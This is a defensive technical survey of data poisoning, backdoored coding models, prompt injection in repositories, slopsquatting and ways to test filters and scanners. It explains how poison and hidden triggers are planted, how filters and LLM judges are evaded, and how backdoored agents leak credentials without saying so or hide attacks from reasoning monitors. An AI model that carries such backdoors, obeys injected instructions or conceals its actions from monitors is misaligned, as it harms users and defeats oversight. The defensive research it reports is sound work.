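A model represents each text it processes as a long list of numbers. Two poisoned examples may share few words and still have similar representations, because the model has learned to react to the same trigger in both. Activation clustering uses this similarity to look for poison. It divides the representations of examples with the same label into two groups and flags the smaller group as suspect. The method relies on the poisoned examples forming their own group. Clean data can also fall into two natural groups, such as code in two programming languages, and the method then flags the smaller one.

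The spectral method looks for a direction in which a few examples lie far from the rest:

1. Train a model on the suspect data.
2. Take all the examples with one label, and record the model's representation *h* of each.
3. Calculate the mean representation μ and subtract it from each one.
4. Find the direction *v* along which the results vary most.
5. Give each example the score ((*h* − μ) · *v*)², the square of its distance from the mean along that direction.
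6. Remove the examples with the highest scores, usually one and a half times as many as the expected number of poisoned ones, and train a new model on the rest.

A small invented dataset has eight examples, each represented by two numbers. Their mean is (2, 2), and they vary most along the diagonal *v* = (0.71, 0.71).

| Example | Representation | Minus the mean | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 0) | (0, −2) | 2 |
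| B | (0, 2) | (−2, 0) | 2 |
| C | (1, 1) | (−1, −1) | 2 |
| D | (2, 1) | (0, −1) | 0.5 |
| E | (1, 2) | (−1, 0) | 0.5 |
| F | (0, 0) | (−2, −2) | 8 |
| G (poisoned) | (6, 4) | (4, 2) | 18 |
| H (poisoned) | (4, 6) | (2, 4) | 18 |

A defender who expects two poisoned examples removes the top three to allow a margin for error. This removes G and H, but also the clean example F.

The method works here because the poison is a quarter of the data, enough to determine the direction of greatest variation. If ε is the poisoned share and *d* is the distance between the centres of the poisoned and clean groups, the poison adds about ε(1 − ε)*d*² to the variance along the line between them. Suppose clean text has a variance of 1 along that line and 2 along its own most variable direction, which might only separate long examples from short ones. The poison then determines the direction of greatest variation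 only if ε(1 − ε)*d*² is greater than 1. This requires *d* to be more than about 7 standard deviations with 100 poisoned examples among 5,140, and more than about 630 with 250 among 100 million. In a large corpus, the method would almost certainly find some harmless difference instead.

Layek and colleagues point out that a defender may also need to know the approximate share of poison or the label the attacker is targeting. Researchers developed these methods mainly for image classifiers, but pretraining text has no labels, so the defender would first have to decide which documents to compare. Training a model on the suspect data just to inspect it is also expensive at pretraining scale.

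### LLM judges and a test of ten filters

An LLM judge reads each example and decides whether it belongs in the training set. It needs no reference dataset and can recognise a harmful answer in any wording. But it usually sees one example at a time, so this method relies on something being visibly wrong with the individual example.

In September 2026, Furukawa and Oprea tested this assumption in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*. They considered a company that fine-tunes a model on mathematics questions and answers from many contributors. A malicious contributor wants the finished model to reveal the other contributors' questions, so they submit ordinary problems with solutions, along with exchanges in which someone asks for a question about a topic, such as matrices, and gets one. With 100 poisoned records, the share of training questions that the researchers could extract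 almost word for word from one model rose from 2.4% to 8.4%.

The researchers mixed the 100 poisoned records with 5,040 clean ones and tried to find them with an LLM judge and three anomaly detectors, which learn what typical text looks like and flag the rest. Each detector read the instructions alone, the responses alone, or both, which makes ten configurations with the judge. They compared results by F1 score:

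F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The score runs from 0 to 1 and is low if either precision or recall is low.

| Filter | Text it read | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVDD | Responses | 38.8% | 36.9% | 0.378 |
| CVDD | Both | 14.3% | 13.6% | 0.139 |
| DATE | Instructions | 40.0% | 2.0% | 0.038 |
| LLM judge | Both | 4.1% | 1.7% | 0.024 |
| SIK | Responses | 2.0% | 2.0% | 0.020 |
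| Five other configurations | | 0% | 0% | 0 |

Half of the configurations caught nothing. The judge did no better than chance: 1.7% of the records it flagged were poisoned, compared with 1.9% of all records. It was instructed to check whether each record suited the task, answered the request, and was safe and respectful of privacy, and an ordinary mathematics question meets all of these criteria. DATE's 40% recall is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers removed duplicate texts before running the detectors, and the percentages imply that DATE found about two of five distinct poisoned instructions among the hundred texts it flagged.

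CVDD probably did best on responses because a response that poses a question is unusual when nearly all the others solve one. It still missed most of the poison, even though the researchers set all three detectors to flag 2% of the texts, close to the true share, which a real defender wouldn't know.

This is one attack on one dataset. A judge told to look for requests to produce questions would presumably have caught many of the records, but a defender can only give that instruction after somebody has thought of the attack.

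### A filter with 98% recall

*TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports far better results on image-text data, which pairs pictures with captions or with questions and answers. Its filter relies on the poisoned examples all pushing the model towards the same mistake. An attacker can't easily avoid this, because a small number of poisoned examples would otherwise have too little effect among the clean ones. For instance, an attacker who wants a model to describe many different pictures with one phrase has to repeat that phrase beside pictures that don't resemble each other.

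TraceGuard uses an existing public model to represent each example's picture and text as numbers, so it doesn't have to train a model on the suspect data. It then takes six measurements of each example. One compares the example's text with the texts of the ten most similar pictures. Others count how often a phrase recurs, or test whether deleting a phrase makes the text fit better with the texts of similar pictures. The filter combines the measurements into five rankings, looks for examples near the top of several, and uses the agreement between rankings to decide how many examples to remove. The defender doesn't need to know which attack was used or what share of the data is poisoned.

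Across 19 attack set-ups, TraceGuard removed an average of 98.4% of the poison and 5.4% of the clean data. The next best filter by recall removed 46.9% of the poison and 23.0% of the clean data. The researchers then trained models on what TraceGuard had left, and the attack worked at most 1% of the time in 13 of the 19 cases. (One of these attacks hardly worked without a filter either.)

High recall did not always stop the attack. The filter removed 91.3% of the poison from an attack called ToxicTextCLIP, but the remaining 8.7% was about as effective as the full set, with the attack's success rate going from 93.1% to 94.0%. In a separate control experiment, removing every poisoned example lowered the success rate to 1.55%.

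In the basic threat model, the attacker can add or alter examples and optimise each one, but can't touch the training process. Li and colleagues also tested attackers who knew exactly how TraceGuard works. For one attack, alternating between two phrasings of the target text cut TraceGuard's recall to 12.67% and raised the attack's success rate after filtering from 1.55% to 16.49%. For another, changing both pictures and wording cut recall to 1%, but it also cut the attack's success rate without a filter from 87% to 8%. Evading TraceGuard can therefore weaken an attack, as expected from the reasoning behind the method, but it doesn't always.

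Two other tests show limits to the filter's usefulness. With one attack, TraceGuard missed the poison at all four tested rates below 5%. On data with no poison, it removed 5% to 10% of examples when they came from a single source and 20% when they came from a mixture of sources. An attacker who targets a small fine-tuning set could plausibly poison 5% of it, but that rate is 20,000 times the share of poison in a corpus with 250 bad documents among 100 million.

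The contrast with Furukawa and Oprea's test comes partly from the data. A filter can compare two independent views of each example in image-text data, but plain text offers only one view, or at best a request and its response. TraceGuard's results are good evidence that examining relationships across a whole dataset can find poison that looks harmless in individual examples, but they don't show how well this would work on web text.

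### What recall is worth in a large corpus

A web text filter with 99% recall and a 1% false positive rate would be better than any measured so far at this scale. In a corpus of 100 million documents, 250 of them poisoned, it would miss two or three poisoned documents and discard about a million clean ones. About one in every 4,000 documents it removed would be poisoned, a precision of about 0.025%.

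That precision would make a bug-reporting tool useless, because at 15 minutes per report, engineers would spend about 1,000 hours for each real fault. A data filter's false alarms don't take up anyone's time, so filtering only uses some computing and loses 1% of the training data. That loss matters mainly if the false alarms are concentrated in one subject. For example, a filter that flags commands and file paths might remove much of the documentation a model learns from to administer computers.

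Recall matters much more. If the attacker needs *n* poisoned documents to remain after filtering and the filter has recall *r*, the attacker must get *n*/(1 − *r*) into the corpus.

| Recall | Poisoned documents left out of 250 | Number needed for 250 to remain |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 2 or 3 | 25,000 |
| 90% | 25 | 2,500 |
| 50% | 125 | 500 |

A filter with 50% recall would leave 125 of 250 poisoned documents. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, attacks with 100 documents failed and attacks with 250 worked, so the developer can't tell whether the model is safe. The attacker can also get 250 documents past the filter by planting twice as many. Based on Graf and colleagues' estimate of the chances of success, this would mean trying about 380,000 pages instead of 190,000, a minor inconvenience. At 99% recall, the attacker would have to try about 19 million pages, and that many similar comments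 might well attract attention. Hu and colleagues conclude that filters need "near-perfect recall".

The table also assumes that the filter catches a random portion of the poison, but filters often catch nearly all of one attack and almost none of another. One of the older filters in the TraceGuard comparison, which checks how well a picture matches its text, removed an average of 36.5% of the poison across 19 attacks. It removed more than 93% in six of them and less than 27% in the other 13. An attacker who can test the filter will choose one of the 13, so a developer should look at a filter's worst result as well as its average.

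*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) describes poison that survived all 11 defences tested, including data-level filters. A developer therefore needs protection that doesn't depend on recognising the poison in the data.

### Records of where data came from

Provenance is a record of each document's origin, such as its web address, collection date, contributor's account and content hash. It lets a developer judge a document by its source even if the text looks harmless. Hu and colleagues recommend preferring trusted sources and giving less weight to anonymous web text.

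This assumes that trustworthy sources carry trustworthy text, but an attacker can post a comment on a respected newspaper's page. The record therefore has to distinguish the page's own text from what visitors added, unless the developer drops comment sections altogether. Open reference works are vulnerable too. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the tokens in Wikipedia. Some datasets are distributed only as lists of web addresses, and an attacker can buy an expired address and put new content there. If the list includes a hash of the original page, anyone who downloads the replacement can tell that it has changed.

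For crowdsourced fine-tuning data, a developer can limit how many examples one account may contribute. The limit would have to be low, because 50 poisoned examples were enough to raise extraction substantially in Furukawa and Oprea's experiments. Somebody with many accounts could still get round it. If one example turns out to be poisoned, records of where each example came from would still let the developer find and remove everything else from the same source without having to recognise each item as poisoned.

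### Auditing the trained model

An audit tests the model itself for planted behaviour. Ordinary evaluation is unlikely to reveal a backdoor. Hu and colleagues' poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean model. The poisoned models also never issued the attacker's command on a standard set of command-line tasks.

One approach is to search for the trigger. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes Neural Cleanse, an early method that reconstructs possible triggers by optimisation and then repairs the model. The search is harder with text, because optimisation can change pixels by tiny amounts but has to replace whole words.

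To test such searches, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (*ToxScreen*, 2026) built about 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. Their auditor has the model's weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, such as obeying harmful requests, but doesn't have the training data or a clean copy of the model. The auditor also doesn't know whether the model has a backdoor.

The simplest method worked best. It adds one candidate word at a time to about 150 test prompts and ranks the candidates by how often the unwanted behaviour appears. With some 24,000 candidates, the planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 cases and in the top three in 17. Searches that use the model's gradients to improve a string step by step never found the trigger. Instead, they found strings that break a model's safety training whether or not it has a backdoor.

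The figure of one half overstates what a real audit would achieve, because the researchers put the planted trigger on the list of candidates and inserted each candidate where the trigger had been during training. An auditor without that knowledge who tried every two-word combination of 24,000 words would have to test 576 million candidates. Some triggers aren't words. In one group of models, the backdoor made the model write negatively whenever a conversation concerned a particular person, however the prompt referred to him.

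False alarms are also a problem. One poisoned model, which was supposed to label messages as safe or unsafe, gave the wrong answer for 97% of random candidates, so a high score could not distinguish the real trigger. Hughes and colleagues could remove most false candidates by also measuring how strongly each one weakens the link between the input and the weights responsible for refusing. They also argue that a model is suspicious in itself if so many strings can subvert it. That seems right, and a developer would have good reason not to release such a model even without finding a backdoor.

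A trigger found by an audit is much stronger evidence than a filter's score because anyone can enter it and watch what the model does, as with a proof of concept for a software vulnerability. The developer can then search the training data for the trigger, use the provenance records to find related documents, and retrain without them. Anthropic calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" partly because the attacker has to choose the poison first, and the defender can then inspect both the data and the model. The defender has this advantage only if the data was kept, and retraining a large model may cost too much to do on suspicion.

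An audit that finds nothing is weak evidence that the model is clean, so the developer should also limit what a hidden backdoor could do. Hu and colleagues recommend checking an agent's actions before they take effect. An agent can work in a sandbox with few permissions, and a person can approve risky commands. These controls don't depend on detecting the trigger. For example, the attack in Hu and colleagues' experiments succeeds only if the agent downloads and runs a script from an unfamiliar address, and a rule can block that.

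## Attacks on AI coding tools and data filters

A team that carefully audits its own training data can still build on a model that someone else has poisoned. An attacker can also tamper with the model's inputs during use, such as a bug report, a package or a code comment, without changing the model itself.

### Models that arrive poisoned

Many teams download a free coding model instead of training one. Anyone can train such a model further and publish the result, so a malicious publisher controls all the added training data. In *Trained to betray*, a November 2026 post from Microsoft, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues warn that poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model) can make a coding agent run an attacker's code on the user's machine.

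*Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), which shares three authors with the Microsoft post, measured how well a poisoned checkpoint works. The researchers started with two small open models, of 4 billion and 9 billion parameters, and about 2,400 records of an agent solving coding tasks correctly. They added poisoned records in which the agent reads something containing a trigger and responds with a harmful command. In some of these, the agent also finishes its ordinary work. They paired each poisoned record with a matching one that had neither the trigger nor the command, so that the model would learn to react only to the trigger.

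The attack worked at least 86% of the time on tasks like those in the training data. In five unfamiliar open-source projects, it never worked with 10 or fewer poisoned records per 100 clean ones. It worked 33% to 63% of the time with 25, depending on the model and the harmful command, and 84% to 95% of the time with 50. The attack also worked, though less reliably, in agent programs that the model had not trained with.

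At the highest rate, poisoned records made up a quarter of the training set. A publisher can easily arrange that, but somebody who slips examples into another team's dataset probably can't. However, Syros and colleagues kept the number of clean records fixed, so the share and the number of poisoned records rose together, and the share may not be what matters. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) varied the numbers of clean and poisoned examples separately in 161 training runs. No backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up almost half of the data, but attacks commonly succeeded from about 1,000. A large shared dataset might therefore be at risk from about a thousand poisoned examples. Their tests resembled the training data, though, so an attack on unfamiliar projects could need more.

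A buyer who runs ordinary benchmarks would see little sign of the poisoning. It lowered the smaller model's score on a set of terminal tasks from 31% to 24%, but a short round of reinforcement learning on clean tasks raised the score to 36%, while the attack's success rate rose slightly to 96%. The larger model didn't recover fully, scoring 47% on SWE-bench Verified compared with 54% before poisoning, mostly because it ran out of time more often. That drop might make a buyer suspicious, but fine-tuning on harmless data can also lower scores.

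The attack is easier to spot in the agent's written reasoning. Syros and colleagues trained the models to acknowledge the trigger in their reasoning before acting on it, so anyone reading the reasoning would have seen the attack. When they left this step out of the training, the attack's success rate in unfamiliar projects fell to 1% for one model and zero for the other. Monitoring the reasoning is still a fragile defence, because other researchers have trained models to carry out an attack while their reasoning looks innocent.

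Pallakonda and colleagues' models leaked the user's credentials in at least 99.6% of triggered conversations and, at standard settings, never mentioned the leak in their final replies. Because users can't detect the leak from the reply, the researchers built a monitor that checks each command before it runs. A small classifier rates the command, and if the rating is critical, a language model reads the conversation to decide whether the user's request justifies the command. On 10,007 commands, the monitor caught every malicious one and wrongly flagged 1.73% of the legitimate ones. All the malicious commands were the same, so the perfect recall shows only that the monitor recognises one command in many settings. False alarms would also outnumber correct ones in practice. If one command in 10,000 were malicious, the monitor would raise about 173 false alarms for each correct one.

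An attacker who can edit a model's stored weights can plant a backdoor without training the model. *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a method called Lazarus, which does this by altering fewer than ten rarely active neurons. Attackers could gain access through a stolen account or a compromised storage system, so models that a company trained itself are exposed too. Microsoft has not seen attackers use the method. According to Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026), frontier agents can identify such edits when they examine the weights.

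Reliable detection requires the original weights for comparison. Ordinary fine-tuning changes many weights, whereas this method makes large changes to a few. The comparison would help less against the Kerkoporta attack, which is a kind of fine-tuning. Pallakonda and colleagues could detect their backdoor from the weights, but only by training a harmless model with the same recipe. A model-sharing site might be able to do this, but most users could not. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends malware scanning as the first defence against code that runs when somebody loads a model file, but a backdoor in the weights isn't code of that kind.

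Earlier attacks of this type targeted the code that a model suggests. In *TrojanPuzzle* (2024), Aghakhani and colleagues poisoned the training data of code-completion models so that they would suggest dangerous code. BleepingComputer reported that the poison got past static analysis and past dataset-cleaning tools that look for known patterns. The poisoned files left out part of the dangerous code, and the model learned to supply it.

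Hu and colleagues leave open whether poisoned pretraining text could make a modern agent write subtle vulnerabilities tailored to each project. Such vulnerabilities would be harder to stop than a fixed command, because the edits would look ordinary to a monitor. Security tests on the finished code might still expose a vulnerability if someone had written a test for it.

### Instructions hidden in a project

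A coding agent receives the user's request, the project's files and messages from strangers as one stream of text. In an attack called prompt injection, an attacker puts an instruction in any of these, and the agent may follow it. The online shop could use a placeholder to keep its database from treating data as instructions, but language models have no equally reliable way to separate the two.

The attacker's task is often easy, because anyone with a GitHub account can open an issue on a public project, and the project's agents may read it. Changing the project's files is harder, because the attacker needs a stolen account or a maintainer who accepts the change.

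In *Beyond the Payload*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) planted malicious code in 20 real projects and gave ordinary tasks in those projects to the agent Codex, running GPT-5.4. An attack counted as successful if a secret stored on the machine reached the researchers' server. Each figure comes from about 480 runs.

| Task | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Run the tests | 45.5% |
| Install and build the project | 24.9% |
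| Add a feature | 14.8% |
| Fix a bug | 8.6% |

Running the tests was the most dangerous task because the malicious code was in a test file, which the agent seldom inspected before running. A person who ran the tests by hand would have been attacked too, so this is only partly a weakness of AI. It complicates the usual advice to check an agent's work by running tests, because in a hostile project running them can set off the attack.

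Zhu and colleagues also gave the agent written security rules, such as a ban on running unverified code. The agent then warned users more often, but the attacks didn't clearly become less successful. Many of the warnings came after the code had run.

Inspecting a repository before an AI coding agent sets it up may not reveal an attack. eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* describes a June 2026 demonstration by Mozilla's 0DIN team using a repository that contained no obvious malicious code. Routine setup steps led Claude Code to fetch malicious code from elsewhere and run it, which gave the team control of the machine.

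Removing hidden text before an agent reads it is a simple defence that has worked well. GitHub doesn't display some parts of an issue, such as HTML comments, but an agent that reads the raw text receives them. In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) collected 43 real attacks that used hidden text and replayed them against five models. One small, fast model carried out 19% of them. When they removed the HTML comments first, no model carried out any. This takes almost no effort, but it doesn't affect instructions in visible text or in the code itself.

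Nakibly and Babo searched a month of GitHub text for 3,721 suspicious phrases, but 116 of the 123 items left after basic filtering were false alarms. Many came from people discussing prompt injection or reporting vulnerabilities.

### Packages that do not exist

Most programs use packages, ready-made code that developers download from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. AI models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. Trying to install one normally fails, but an attacker who notices the invented name can register it and upload malicious code, which the next developer or agent to follow the same advice will install. The attacker needs only an account on the registry. *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026) credits Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation with naming this attack "slopsquatting".

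The standard measurement of how often models name nonexistent packages is a 2025 study by Spracklen and colleagues, *We Have a Package for You!*, which generated 576,000 code samples with 16 models. On average, 5.2% of the packages that commercial models named did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. The samples contained 205,474 different nonexistent package names.

*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) tested five frontier models and found that they invented package names at rates between 3.63% and 5.02%, about the same as the best commercial models in 2024. All five models invented 104 names in common. These names are the most useful to an attacker, because registering just one could catch users of any of the five models.

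Checking that a package exists before installing it no longer works as a defence once an attacker has registered the name. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) found that half of the package names invented by small models running on a user's own computer were already on PyPI, as low-quality placeholders or lookalikes of real packages. Its detector also checks for these, and prompts the same model or a different one to try again when a package looks wrong. With the detector, 76% of 300 prompts ended in code without invented packages. Some of the prompts were meant to bait the model into inventing packages, so that figure probably understates the detector's success on ordinary work.

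A team can avoid the problem more simply by letting agents install only packages from an approved list. Someone then has to review each new package, which takes time, but most projects don't add one every day.

### Comments that mislead a reviewer

A model that reviews code also reads comments and function names, which can be false. Suppose an attacker, who needs only permission to propose changes, submits a new page for an online shop that inserts the customer's name directly into a database command. The attacker could add a false comment that the login gateway has already removed dangerous characters, or pass the name through a function called `safe_name` that returns it unchanged. If this misleads the model, the maintainer sees tidy code that the reviewing agent has approved.

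No well-established figure exists for how often such comments deceive current models. A team can measure this for its own reviewer by submitting the same vulnerable code with and without reassuring comments and comparing the verdicts. Removing all comments before a security review would block the trick but also remove true information about who may call a function and what input it expects.

Projects can make the problem worse by passing messages between their own agents in hidden comments. In ten projects, Nakibly and Babo found 47 such messages that recorded an approval or a skipped check. Anyone who can comment on the project can write an identical message, and an agent that relies on the format can't tell the forgery from the original. A project should record approvals somewhere that outsiders can't write.

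The best way to check the code itself is to run it. If the injection test from the shop returns other people's orders, the page is vulnerable regardless of the comment. But a test can reveal only the faults it targets. An attacker could also leave out the comment and plant an insecure pattern elsewhere in the project, since agents tend to copy what they find there.

### Text written to pass a data filter

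Attackers can target a data filter in much the same way, by writing text that it scores highly. They need to control some of the text that reaches the filter. A copy of the filter helps a great deal, because they can score each draft in private and publish only the highest-scoring ones. The defender would see well-written documents with good scores.

Changing a page's style probably isn't enough to get it past a quality filter. Pages rewritten to look like Wikipedia scored higher on FineWeb-Edu's classifier, but their average score stayed well below the threshold, so only pages that were already close to it would get through. However, an attacker can produce far more drafts than are needed. If one draft in 20 passed, 5,000 drafts would yield 250 documents, which was enough to plant a simple backdoor in one set of experiments. Hu and colleagues had a language model write 500,000 poisoned documents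 by combining 20 technical fields, 500 topics in each field and 50 styles. They added these to an already filtered collection, so their experiments don't show how many would have passed the filters.

Ordinary quality filters are not designed to stop planted comments. In Graf and colleagues' simulation, the filters removed pages with planted comments only slightly more often than the same pages with their original comments.

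An LLM judge can miss poisoned examples that look harmless individually. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes an attacker who poisons agents' training data without touching the dataset. The attacker puts triggers on pages or in tools that an agent will use while a developer records its actions, so the recordings contain the bad behaviour. Widely used safety tools classified every poisoned recording as benign.

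A judge is also vulnerable to prompt injection, since a document may contain instructions about which score to give. If the judge has no tools or network access, the worst result is a wrong score. Developers can estimate how often such attacks succeed by adding known bad documents with these instructions to the judge's queue.

### Corrupting the filter's own examples

An attacker may instead tamper with the filter's training data. InfoQ's *Understanding ML Model Poisoning* lists label flipping, which means giving training examples the wrong labels, as a common technique. If an attacker marks vulnerable functions as safe in a vulnerability detector's training set, the detector learns to overlook them. The attacker must be able to supply or relabel examples, which is easiest when the developer collects them from the public.

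The DataComp-LM filter shows how this could happen with a quality classifier. Some of its 200,000 examples of good text were popular posts from a Reddit forum, so readers' votes helped to decide what counted as good. Suppose an attacker gets 20 posts containing an unusual phrase into those examples, and the phrase otherwise occurs on one web page in a million. An ideal classifier that judged a page by this phrase alone would give it a score of

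0.0001 / (0.0001 + 0.000001) ≈ 0.99.

The attacker could then add the phrase to poisoned pages to help them pass the filter. A real classifier combines all the words on a page, so one phrase would count for much less. The attack might well need many more posts, and no published experiment seems to have measured how many it would take.

The developer might not notice the attack, because the classifier's accuracy would look normal on held-out examples from the same source. A test set from a different source, with labels that people have checked, is better. The developer can also train separate classifiers on examples from different sources and read the pages on which they disagree most. Neither check has a measured success rate against this attack, but both are worth doing because they also catch accidental errors.

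### Documented incidents

The attacks described so far are mostly laboratory work. Those found in real use relied largely on stolen access and tampered downloads.

Nakibly and Babo's census covers about 143 million GitHub issues, proposed changes and comments from late August 2025 to September 2026. They found 43 attacks, about one in 3.3 million items, and another four in projects' introductory files. More than half targeted the agents that maintainers use to sort issues, review changes or run tests. In July 2026, for example, somebody filed a plausible bug report with Google's Gemini CLI project. The report contained hidden instructions for the project's agent to copy an access token to a place where it could leak. Nakibly and Babo counted attempts, most of which may have failed.

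On 5 June 2026, an attacker used a contributor's account to add configuration files to one of Microsoft's repositories. According to StepSecurity, a security company, the files ran code as soon as a developer opened the project in an AI coding tool or code editor. GitHub disabled 73 Microsoft repositories a few hours later. The National CIO Review's *Microsoft Disables Dozens of GitHub Repos After Security Breach* reports that Microsoft later restored some of them.

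*A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026), from the news site anoni.net, describes two cases that became public in October. In one, an instruction file found in a Downloads folder was meant to make Codex install a malicious package. In the other, a tampered copy of the Claude Code extension was in the Cursor code editor's marketplace for about 11 hours on 29 October. The copies on Anthropic's own channels were unaffected. Microsoft's *Inside a malicious Claude Code-branded extension and its persistent SSH backdoor* (2026) found that the extension installed a backdoor for lasting remote access.

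In November, attackers published two malicious releases of Microsoft's package for building AI agents. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Microsoft Agent Framework Releases Poisoned With Credential Stealer* that the releases stole credentials for Microsoft's cloud services and GitHub's automation system whenever Python started.

None of these incidents depended on a poisoned model or an evaded data filter. Such attacks would be harder to notice, so their absence here is only weak evidence that nobody has tried them. For now, though, a team with limited time should probably secure its accounts, packages and extensions before it works on defenses against model tampering.

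### Comparing the countermeasures

| Countermeasure | What it can stop | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Limited permissions | Actions that the agent has no right to take | Misuse of the rights it does have |
| Isolated execution | Theft of secrets kept outside the sandbox, and sending data out if the network is restricted | Malicious code that the agent leaves in the project |
| Pinned dependencies | Unexpected new versions of a package | A bad version that the team itself approved |
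| Verified sources | Imitations and invented packages | A genuine publisher whose account an attacker has stolen |
| Running the code | False claims in comments, and faults that a test targets | Behaviour that waits for a trigger |

Limited permissions and isolation are the most generally useful defenses, because they work whether the harmful command came from a poisoned model, a bug report or a package. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, an attack succeeded only when a secret reached an outside server. A sandbox with no secrets, or with no route to that server, would have stopped every attack. Many agents need network access to install packages, but a team can limit that access to an internal copy of the approved packages.

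Isolating the agent doesn't make its code safe to use. Even in a perfectly sealed sandbox, a poisoned agent could write a vulnerability into the shop's code, which the team would then release. The code still needs review and security tests before it leaves the sandbox.

Pinning means recording the exact version of each package, preferably with a hash of its contents, so that an update can't arrive unnoticed. A project pinned to an earlier release of Microsoft's agent package would not have automatically installed the malicious releases. But the tool must check that it received the pinned version. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) describes Plugin4Shell, a flaw that researchers disclosed in September. Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI all requested the pinned version of a plugin without confirming that they had received it.

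Verifying the source can also miss attacks, since Microsoft's agent package was genuine and the June attacker used a real contributor's account. Waiting a few days before installing any new release would have avoided the tampered Cursor extension, which was available for only 11 hours. Waiting also leaves known vulnerabilities open for longer, so a team needs an exception for urgent security fixes.

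Tests and proofs of concept remain the best evidence about code, but they should run in a sandbox that holds no credentials, since the project under test may be malicious. Requiring human approval for commands also helps if people receive few requests. Pallakonda and colleagues point out that users who start by reviewing every command often switch to automatic approval once the agent has been right for a while. It is better to require approval only for actions with serious consequences, such as changing permissions, and to rely on the sandbox to contain the rest.

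## Testing an AI tool before relying on it

A sandbox limits the damage a tool can do, but a team must still decide which of the tool's verdicts to accept without checking. That decision depends mostly on how often the tool makes mistakes that nobody would notice.

### Who would notice each mistake

A team can start by writing down the mistakes a tool could make and who would find out about each one.

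| Tool | Mistake | Who would notice |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability scanner | Reports a fault that isn't there | The engineer who tries to reproduce it |
| Vulnerability scanner | Misses a real fault | Nobody, until someone else finds it |
| Coding agent | Writes a page that doesn't work | Whoever tries the page |
| Coding agent | Writes a working page that leaks orders | Nobody, until an attack |
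| Data filter | Discards good documents | Perhaps a developer, if the model turns out weak in one subject |
| Data filter | Keeps a poisoned document | Nobody, until the trigger appears |

A team has to measure deliberately how often an AI tool misses vulnerabilities or poisoned examples. Ordinary use reveals the tool's false alarms, because reviewers spend time on them that the team can count, but a miss produces no report. A scanner that gets worse at finding faults may even seem to improve, because it sends fewer reports.

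Unnoticed mistakes also cause further mistakes. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, gave ten coding agents series of 20 requests from the histories of real Python projects. Each request built on the code the agent had left after the previous one. Agents completed about 95% of requests taken one at a time, but only 51% of the series ended with everything working. When hidden tests had confirmed that an agent's own code was correct, the agent did nearly as well building on it as on human code. The next request failed about twice as often if the code contained errors that the agent's own tests had missed.

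These were functional errors, which at least made later work fail. A vulnerability in working code can go unnoticed for much longer.

### Planting known faults

A team can measure how many faults a tool misses by planting some and counting how many it finds. To test a vulnerability scanner, the team can copy a project and undo some of its past security repairs. The team should also write some new faults, since the model may remember the public ones from training. A proof-of-concept exploit should work on each planted fault and fail on the repaired code. Otherwise, the planted fault may not be a real vulnerability, and the scanner may be right to ignore it.

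For a data filter, the team mixes poisoned documents into a copy of the ordinary data. In either case, the people who run the tool shouldn't know which items are planted. A fault counts as found only if the tool identifies that specific fault, because a scanner that gave a vague warning about every file would otherwise score 100%.

Suppose a filter finds 57 of 60 planted items. Its estimated recall is 95%, but another 60 items of the same kind would probably give a slightly different figure. If *p* is the share found and *n* the number planted, a common formula for the 95% interval (the Wilson interval) is

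(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96.

If the filter finds 57 of 60 planted items, the interval for its detection rate runs from about 86% to 98%. Out of 250 poisoned documents, it would miss about 35 at the lower end and 5 at the upper end, so a cautious team plans for 35. If the team planted 600 items and the filter found 570, the interval would narrow to about 93% to 96%.

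Even a tool with a perfect test score may miss some faults. If a tool misses a share *m* of faults, the chance that it catches all *n* planted ones is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when *m* is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. A tool that catches 60 out of 60 could therefore miss 5% of such faults. To support a claim of 99% recall, it must catch about 300 out of 300.

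The same rule applies to false alarms. If a scanner raises none on 300 sound functions, its false positive rate could still be 1%, which would mean about 100 false alarms in a program with 10,000 functions.

These calculations assume that the planted items are a random sample of the faults the tool will encounter, and that each is a separate test. Sixty copies of one SQL injection with different variable names are closer to one test than to 60. Pallakonda and colleagues' command monitor, for example, had perfect recall on one repeated command.

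Overall recall can also be high when a tool is weak on one kind of fault. Suppose the 60 faults are 50 injections and 10 missing permission checks, and the tool finds all the injections but only seven of the missing checks. Overall recall is still 95%, but recall on missing permission checks is 70%, with an interval of about 40% to 89%. Since models often get access rules wrong, a team that cares about those rules should plant many more than ten missing checks. The test can't measure recall for kinds of fault that nobody planted.

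Attackers will look for those kinds, so some of the test items should come from a person who is trying to beat the filter. That person needs a copy of the filter, a fixed amount of time and a rule that every item must still do harm. For code, the proof of concept must still work, and for poison, a small model trained on the items must still learn the planted behaviour. Without the rule, the tester might evade the filter with harmless items. In one TraceGuard experiment, changes that cut the filter's recall to 1% also ruined most of the attack.

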